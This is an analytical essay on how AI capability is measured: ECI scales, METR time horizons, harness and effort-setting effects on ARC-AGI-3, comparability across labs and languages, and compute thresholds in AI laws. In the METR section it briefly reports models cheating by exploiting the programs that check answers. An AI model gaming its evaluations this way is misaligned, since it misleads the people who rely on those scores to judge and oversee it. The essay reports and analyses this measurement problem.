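Researchers already treat differences in ECI scores as distances. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median academic paper testing language models used models 10.45 points behind the best available, which it describes as 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Ranking the models is enough to show that researchers test outdated ones. But the "1.3 times" comparison and the finding that the gap grows by about four points a year are meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of capability throughout the scale.

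### Converting ECI points into doublings

Epoch AI says that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. The record ECI score has since been rising by about 15 points a year, which implies a doubling every four months. The recent measured figure is one every three to four months. The conversion also works for the period before April 2024, when the record rose by 8.3 points a year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR's chart showed for years.

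Some of this agreement is built in. The 5-point figure describes models that existed at the launch, so applying it to the trend in those models' ECI scores should roughly reproduce the trend in their time horizons. A proper test would use only models released after the launch.

If 5 ECI points always equalled one doubling of the time horizon, both measures would have sped up by the same proportion in 2024. Epoch estimates that the ECI sped up by about 85% and time horizons by about 40%. These estimates are uncertain enough that the true speedups could be equal, but it is also possible that the number of points per doubling changes over time.

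The match shows at best that the two measures have moved together at a fairly constant rate, so either can serve as a rough check on the other. It doesn't show that equal steps on them are equal amounts of capability. Two thermometers filled with the same liquid will agree even if the liquid expands unevenly. The ECI and METR's chart could agree for a similar reason, since they use similar curves, cover many of the same models, and include a good deal of programming.

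### What a scale can do without a natural unit

The best reply to Lewis is that a scale can be useful without measuring a natural quantity. Epoch AI claims less for the ECI than its readers often do. It says that other things people care about don't necessarily rise with the index, and it describes its method as "just an early attempt".

Stretching parts of an index's scale doesn't change the order in which it ranks models. A rule that applies to every model above a certain score therefore doesn't need each point to represent the same increase in capability, though it does need the ranking to be right near the threshold. A limit on how many points AI can gain per year does need equal points, because otherwise the same limit could be strict at one level and lax at another.

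Some comparisons of speed also remain valid. If one laboratory takes six months to get from 150 to 160 and another takes a year, the first was faster over that stretch, however much capability a point represents. This comparison fails when the laboratories cover different stretches, such as 150 to 160 for one and 160 to 170 for the other.

Epoch AI treats changes in slope as signs of faster or slower progress. If the index's units are unevenly spaced, steady progress could look like gradual acceleration, so a gentle bend is weak evidence. A sudden break is stronger evidence unless the tests changed at the same time, as they did in 2024.

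Prediction is a more demanding use, because a prediction can turn out wrong. Zhu hid one benchmark of professional or multi-step work at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors raised this only to 81%. The average did better than the three factors under another family of statistical methods, though those methods predicted less well overall. Krumdick and colleagues needed only 16 well-chosen questions to predict a new model's accuracy on 112 other tasks, with an average error below seven percentage points. They estimated several abilities for each model, but estimating a single ability worked about as well when the questions were few and fixed in advance.

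These predictions all use scores on one set of test questions to predict scores on another. Zhu notes that they don't show how well the scores predict professional work assessed independently of the benchmarks. Most of Krumdick and colleagues' tasks were short questions with clear answers.

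## Can human working time serve as the unit?

An ECI score is hard to interpret on its own, but everyone knows what an hour's work is, so METR measures AI models in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It does not measure how long the model takes, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

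### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the edition it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Each comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result.

METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, typically with about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Next it runs the model on every task six times, looks for cheating, and fits a curve that relates success to length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

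ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. A higher α means a more capable model, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each of five lengths, six times each:

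| Human time | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 57 of 60 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 48 of 60 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 3 of 60 | 5% |

The best-fitting curve has α ≈ 4.30 and β ≈ 0.717. It gives a 50% time horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 17 minutes.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

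### From 3.5 minutes to 16 hours

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% time horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models, so published values depend on when METR calculated them.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | before the correction |
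| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours | after |

A model's measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original collection and more than an hour longer on the larger one.

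The original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For the period since 2024, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new ones, both before the correction. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 274-fold in three years. That is about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

### Why the measure reached its ceiling

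METR can locate a model's 50% point only if it has enough tasks that the model often fails. In February, METR (2026) already described its enlarged task collection as nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and that the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% point is 8.5 to 55 hours. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

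In the invented example, suppose a stronger model succeeds in 90% of runs on the 256-minute tasks and 70% on the 1,024-minute tasks. A curve through those two points reaches 50% success at about 41 hours, far beyond the longest task. If the model had succeeded in 36 of the 60 runs on the longest tasks instead of 42, the estimate would be 23 hours. *How to game the METR plot* similarly argues that luck or overfitting on a few long tasks can raise a model's time horizon.

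How cheating is scored has an even larger effect. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the program that checks the answers. Counting such runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

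Longer tasks would help, but people have to be timed on them. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacks valid human timings for 29% of its tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. Few of the long tasks have measured times. Timing four attempts at each of fifty tasks that take a working month would require 32,000 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed elsewhere, that would cost $4.8 million for a collection that might stay useful for a year.

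*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes to predict human times from models' results, which would avoid a new timing study for every benchmark. But times predicted this way are not independent evidence about people, and that independence was the reason for using hours.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR nonetheless released an update on 20 November 2026 with tasks that should take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but remain weaker where the work requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

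### Whose hour is it?

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the project when they start a task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and accepts that its times are probably too long for someone who does the work every day. The writer Ramez Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference could be as much as tenfold. At tenfold, Mythos Preview's 16 hours would be 1.6 hours for a specialist.

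In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much such problems matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

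The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, because multiplying all the human times by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. But METR may have timed better engineers on the harder tasks, which could distort the trend too. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast time horizons have grown than of how long they are. That would be a problem for a legal limit of, say, 40 hours, which depends on their length.

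Even a doubling of the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their alternative curve, which allows for this flat stretch, predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. They also estimated each model's ability on a scale without time units. After rescaling, the estimates were almost identical to METR's published time horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of working time.

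### Does the unit work outside software?

METR says a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean a model can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. The trends were similar across fields, but the time horizons themselves were very different, and much of the data was less reliable. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

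This reply supports METR's case for rapid progress but weakens the case for a single number of hours, since each field would need its own. More fundamentally, the time a task takes humans may not predict how hard it is for AI. METR found only a weak link between the two on tasks that involve understanding video. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and co-authors that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the link is weak, a time horizon is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do.

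The fast growth may also be specific to some fields. The measures in which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically.

### Half the time, or four times in five?

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that reliability is the main weakness of current AI. The choice of success rate greatly affects the measured time horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original tasks, the model had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes.

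METR replies that measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty ones could ruin the result. This is a fair objection to using 99%, but it doesn't justify making 50% the headline figure. Marcus notes that the existing tasks still leave plenty of room to measure time horizons at 80%. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 4 hours, well within the range that METR can measure.

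METR also expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since those at 50% and 80% have followed similar trends. Real work may not follow this pattern.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and few penalties for mistakes, while most jobs involve other people, unclear aims and results that no program can score. METR acknowledges these differences. It found that models did worse on its messier tasks and scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of checking it automatically.

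Using data from inside the laboratories, Naam estimates that agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Naam calculates that extrapolating METR's chart from ECI scores gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and concludes that real progress is much slower than the chart implies.

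OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, gives success rates that allow a rough check. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each pair of figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives:

| Time horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
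|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% values are extrapolated from much longer tasks. But if the calculation is roughly right, the 50% time horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% time horizon hardly grew. Naam and METR could then both be right about the speed of progress, because they would be describing different success rates. The figures may also understate progress if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve.

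Success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

### Other units from working life

METR has tried two alternatives. One is the "expenditure horizon", introduced in July 2026, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

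Measuring in dollars puts labour, computing and the cost of failed ideas on one scale, and it counts partial improvements. But METR had only one task, and it based its estimate of human costs on interviews with two contributors and a guess from an AI model.

The other alternative measures how much human time an AI saves. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers each had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from an AI model assigned at random. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This measure works without tasks that AI can't finish alone. However, the result comes from a pilot with one task, and the pilot didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

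The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as design and video work. Its score is the share of projects for which an agent's work would be acceptable to a client. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The index covers far more than programming, and a customer's willingness to pay is a better test than an automatic check. But it covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely and deliver as files, and people have to judge the results.

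In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare an AI model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At its launch in September 2025, they rated the best model's work as equal or better in just under half of the cases. By December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. GDPval covers many more occupations than METR's tasks, but its tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, so they leave out much of the messiness of a job. The percentages also don't measure how much better the model's winning work was or how bad its failures were.

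Two tests of paid work gave launch results of about 48% and 2.5% within two months of each other. Those results are now old, but they show that using real work as a unit still requires choosing which work. The difference persists with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led the ECI.

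Revenue covers the most, since it includes everything customers pay AI companies for, in any field or language. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that it was close to $70 billion. A developer can't raise its revenue by training on test questions. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing and available computing power, and a model that anyone can download may earn its maker almost nothing. Revenue also misses models that companies haven't released. The models behind the recent speedup at Anthropic were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so revenue would have reflected their abilities late, if at all.

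### Is a familiar unit worth the narrow coverage?

Human working time can probably serve as the unit for informing the public. A rise from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours is more informative to a reader than a rise from 126 to 174 on an arbitrary scale, provided the report makes clear that the tasks are mostly software. The newspaper article *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that METR's chart has caught the public's attention more than any other data on AI progress.

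Human working time is not a suitable unit for a yardstick that laboratories and governments have to share. The estimate is least certain for the strongest models, the ones any limit would apply to, and GPT-5.6 Sol could have been on either side of a 40-hour limit. Because the unit is familiar, people are also more inclined to read "16 hours" as two days of an employee's work, which METR itself says is wrong.

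A rule written in hours would have to specify the tasks, the people METR or another body timed, the success rate and the treatment of cheating. Negotiators would have to agree on each of these, just as they would on the benchmarks behind an ECI score. Hours are more useful as a second figure beside a broader index, to show what a given score can mean in one field of work.

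## Can scores be compared across laboratories, languages and kinds of system?

Any score describes a model under particular test conditions, including the harness, the effort setting, the tester's budget, and any safeguards that block a question or pass it to another model. Two honest testers can therefore publish very different scores for the same model.

### One model, two scores on the same day

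ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. People can solve every game, and a model scores well by finishing levels in few moves relative to the number people need.

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published its results on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the score and cost at every effort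 setting:

| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

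Astra's best score was 62.7% without OpenAI's memory features and 99.9% with them. Its worst score with them was 34 points higher than its best score without them, and every run with them cost less.

The second harness followed a dispute over an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the two memory settings it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

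François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that a harness must not contain knowledge of the benchmark, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as conceding "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings. He would accept this if the tester reported the settings and the cost.

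ARC Prize treats only scores from the Standard harness as comparable between developers, because every model gets the same interface. It also thinks a truly general system should be able to work with that interface. One objection is that OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness, which removes that reasoning, handicaps them more than a model trained to keep good notes. Both harnesses are defensible, since the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions and the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer can get.

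Comparing scores from different harnesses is not defensible, and many news outlets did so. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, obtained with memory features, with Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. That makes Astra's score 13 times Sol's. With the Standard harness for both, it is eight times. With memory features for both, the nearest comparison is 99.9% with 38.3%, or 2.6 times, although OpenAI obtained Sol's figure on a different set of games. The size of the jump therefore depends on the harness, even between two models from the same company.

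Other companies can build harnesses too. TNW reports that one made by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newer model was the first to reach 100%. That is 0.1 points above the older Astra's score on the Provider Adapter harness, but 37.3 points above its score on the Standard one.

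### How much should a tester spend?

A model's effort setting also makes a large difference to its composite score. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, at about ten times the cost per task. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored one point higher at full effort than Opus did at its lowest setting. The range of GPT-6.1 Sol's scores across effort settings grew from 10 points on version 4.3 to 20 on version 5, probably because the new version has more long tasks on which extra work improves results.

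A higher effort setting doesn't always improve a model's score. Astra did best at its high setting, which is below its top setting, on both the physics benchmark CritPt and ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. A tester who ran only the top setting would have missed both of these scores.

| Model and setting | Intelligence Index v5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
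| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

Testers can deal with this in three ways. One is to report each model's best result, which ranks Opus 5.5 first. This suits questions about what is possible, such as how far the frontier has moved or whether a model could help with an attack, since a determined attacker will pay for whichever setting works. But it rewards developers for offering ever more expensive settings, and it needs a rule about which settings count. According to TNW, one of OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a reasoning level customers can't buy.

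Models rank differently under a fixed budget. With $1.50 to spend on each task, a buyer choosing from the table could get a score of 55 from GPT-6.1 Sol or 35 from Opus 5.5. A fixed budget suits buyers and anyone comparing how efficiently laboratories turn money into results, but it makes scores depend on prices, which are business decisions. If Anthropic halved its prices, Opus 5.5 could work at higher effort within the same budget and would score higher, even though the model was the same. Limiting the number of tokens avoids this problem, but the same number of tokens takes more computation in a large model than in a small one.

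The third way is to plot score against cost for every setting. On this curve, Opus 5.5 gains about 7 points on average each time the cost doubles. This is the best choice for a researcher or regulator who doesn't know how much users will spend, and a series of curves shows how fast a given level of ability gets cheaper. But when two curves cross, which model is ahead depends on the cost, so this method can't always produce the single ranking that makes an index easy to use.

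### When a second model answers some of the questions

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share a base model, but Fable 5 has filters for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model. When a question triggers a filter, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis measured it in about 8% of tasks in its own tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

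Suppose the main model would solve 70% of the rerouted tasks and its substitute solves 50%. Rerouting 8% of all tasks then lowers the overall score by 1.6 points, which is more than the gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra in October. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* at least labels its result as that of a pair of models. Customers need that score because they get the pair, but a government worried that someone might steal the main model, or use it without the filters, needs a score for that model alone.

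### Laboratories' own figures and independent runs

Developers' figures are sometimes close to independent ones. OpenAI reported 64.6% for Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, and Artificial Analysis measured 63%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reported 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% and 52.0%, so Astra's lead was 7.1 points in the independent test, compared with 2.1 in OpenAI's figures.

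Gaps of this size can arise without dishonesty. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the saved version of the model, the harness and the particular run. But a company can bias its score by choosing which run to publish. If repeated runs scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five will be about 3.5 points too high on average.

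Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that the company had changed five numbers after publication. According to TNW, Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% to 99.99% between the draft for journalists and the live version. OpenAI probably switched effort settings, because the lower figure matches ARC Prize's result at max effort and the higher one is close to its result at high effort. Two Stanford researchers see such changes as gaming. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what they changed.

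Developers also choose which tests to report, and this can distort comparisons more than a few points of noise. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collects published scores for Indian and foreign models. The Indian company Sarvam AI reports that its largest model scored 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500, but the leading foreign developers no longer report either test because both are saturated. On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools allowed, Sarvam's model scored 11.2 and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7.

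That is good evidence of a gap for one Indian model, but there is no evidence either way for most of the others. Of the 12 developers that the Indian government supports, 10 have published no scores in the fields that Agarwal and Jain studied. Agarwal and Jain warn against treating missing scores as evidence that a model lacks ability.

Independent testing solves this problem, because the tester chooses the benchmarks and runs them on every model. Even competitors find the results useful. Google DeepMind quotes Intelligence Index scores for its own models beside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the test conditions aren't perfectly uniform. Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model write answers as long as its developer allows, so some models can reason at greater length than others.

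### Anthropic's private index

Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from Epoch AI's code. It covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Its scores can't be compared with the public ones, even though the two versions share a name and formula.

Few results connect the public tests to the private ones, so the link between their scales is weak. If those results make the private tests look 3 points harder than they are, every model scored mainly on private tests will get an index score about 3 points too high. When Anthropic compares two of its own models on the same private tests, most of that error cancels out. The private index can therefore help show whether Anthropic's progress is speeding up, but not whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI.

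### Models that a public index cannot see

A public index includes only models that their makers have let someone test. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index on 27 October 2026, Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Google's best entry was Gemini 4 Argon with 50. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place, and Google DeepMind lists that model at 59. Google can't have trained Carbon in a day, so the index had the wrong leader at launch and understated Google's best score by nine points. Outsiders don't know how long Google had been using Carbon by then.

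In June, Claude Fable 5 led the index with 60, but Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that it was unavailable at the time, so Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, was the highest-scoring model people could use. An index therefore needs a stated rule on whether to rank unavailable models.

The ECI record is rising by 14 points a year, so a laboratory that keeps a record-setting model to itself for six months hides about 7 points of progress. It would hide more if research inside the laboratories is speeding up, as METR's November estimate for Anthropic suggests. A limit based on a public index could therefore take effect only after a laboratory had been using the model for months.

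### Other languages

Artificial Analysis publishes a Multilingual Index for 16 languages, including Hindi, Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, alongside its mainly English Intelligence Index. The Multilingual Index uses about 400 multiple-choice questions per language. A score of 85% on 400 questions has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a small gap between two languages may be due to chance. The Multilingual Index also covers much less than the Intelligence Index. A model could answer questions in Bangla nearly as well as in English and still do badly on a long office project with Bangla documents.

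Two models with the same English score can differ greatly in how useful they are to someone in Lagos or Dhaka. If a government pays for a model trained on its country's own languages, as India's does, an English index would also show little of the benefit.

Adding translated tests to an index like the ECI wouldn't fully solve this. If every model scored 15 points lower in Yoruba than in English, the calculation would treat the Yoruba version as a harder test and leave the models' capability scores almost unchanged, so the index wouldn't show the shared weakness. To detect it, the index's makers would have to assume that the two versions are equally hard, or check by giving them to fluent speakers of each language.

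### Images, speech and robots

Composite scores already mix text and images to some extent. In the GDP.pdf benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives models the text of each document and adds page images for models that accept them. A text-only model therefore takes a different test, and may fail a whole task because it can't see a chart. That result is fair for a buyer who works with such documents, but less fair as a measure of reasoning.

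Speech scores are the easiest to compare with text scores, because a tester can give the same model the same questions in writing and aloud. If a model answered 68% correctly when the questions were written and 60% when they were spoken, the 8-point difference would measure the accuracy lost with speech. The same method works for pages that a tester can supply as text or as images.

Robots are much harder to include. A robot's success depends on its cameras, motors and grip as well as on the model that controls it, so its hardware becomes part of the harness. Google announced a separate Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics, and most language models have never controlled a robot. If only one or two systems had scores on both text and robotics tests, the link between the scales would depend on the quirks of those systems. If one of them had a good robot hand, for example, text models would look better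 or worse than they are.

People could also provide a link between scores for different kinds of system, since they can read, listen and handle objects. A tester could report what share of people a system beats at each activity. But people and AI models have such different strengths that they don't fit one scale even on written tests. The percentages would show how each system compares with people at each activity, but not how to convert a score for writing essays into one for folding laundry.

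### What would make scores comparable

ARC Prize has published the kind of protocol that comparison requires. It releases its testing code, the settings for each model and, for ARC-AGI-3, a replay of every game. It labels each result with the harness used, and gives a model tools only if the settings file specifies them. Academic researchers rarely go this far. Gringras and Salahshoor found that, among the papers they could read in full, only 18.4% gave the test date, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details.

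Small omissions can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine test conditions each let a model show 95% of what it can do, and the losses are independent, the test will show 0.95^9, or 63%, of its full ability. This is only an illustration, because in practice a strength in one condition can make up for a weakness in another.

A stated budget helps only if the tester keeps to it. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, but all 12 of its Astra runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. The foundation published those costs, so readers can allow for them, but a smaller developer whose model ran under the cap could fairly complain.

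Results also need confidence intervals. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each three times. Astra's 63% has a margin of error of about 6.5 points if the three attempts at each task are independent, and about 11 if they always have the same result. Its four-point lead over Opus 5.5 is therefore weak evidence that it is better at scientific work in general. ARC Prize runs each test only once, which may partly explain why Astra, on the Standard harness, scored 17.5% at low effort but 35.2% with no reasoning.

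The last requirement is access to a model before its release, with enough time to test it. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 before launch, with Anthropic's cooperation. ARC Prize also had a score ready on launch day, but its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testing window was too short to run ARC-AGI-3 at more than one effort setting.

Early access doesn't guarantee early publication either. ARC Prize promises to publish results for unreleased models within 30 days of their public release, so it has no deadline for models that are never released.

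## What could stand in for risk?

A capability score shows what a model can do in a test, but a regulator who wants to prevent harm needs to know how dangerous the model is. Nobody can measure that directly. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have so far settled for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

### The thresholds in the law

The European Union's AI Act keeps its heaviest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* places a model in this class if benchmarks and other tools show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It therefore uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. The law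 firm Mishcon de Reya quotes a recital of the Act that calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

American states set the threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of SB 53 in the legislation database AGORA, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because this is a definition rather than a presumption, a developer can't exempt a model above the threshold by showing that it is harmless.

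New York and Illinois followed. The New York State Senate (2026) used the same definition in its January bill to amend the state's RAISE Act, and the governor signed an amended act on 27 March, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses the definition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois governor signed that act on 6 July.

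| Law | Training compute above | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 15 days | no |
| New York RAISE Act (January bill) | 10^26 | 72 hours | no |
| Illinois (bill before signature) | 10^26 | 72 hours | yes, for large developers |

GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

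California's law mostly requires paperwork from developers who cross the threshold. They have to publish a report on each new frontier model, and those with revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't forbid anyone to train or release a model above the threshold. A rough proxy is good enough for duties this light, because a mistake only means that a company writes some unnecessary reports, but it would be a much worse basis for a ban.

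### Why lawmakers chose computation

Before there is a model to test, a developer knows roughly how much computation training will use. So California's law covers anyone who has started training and intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

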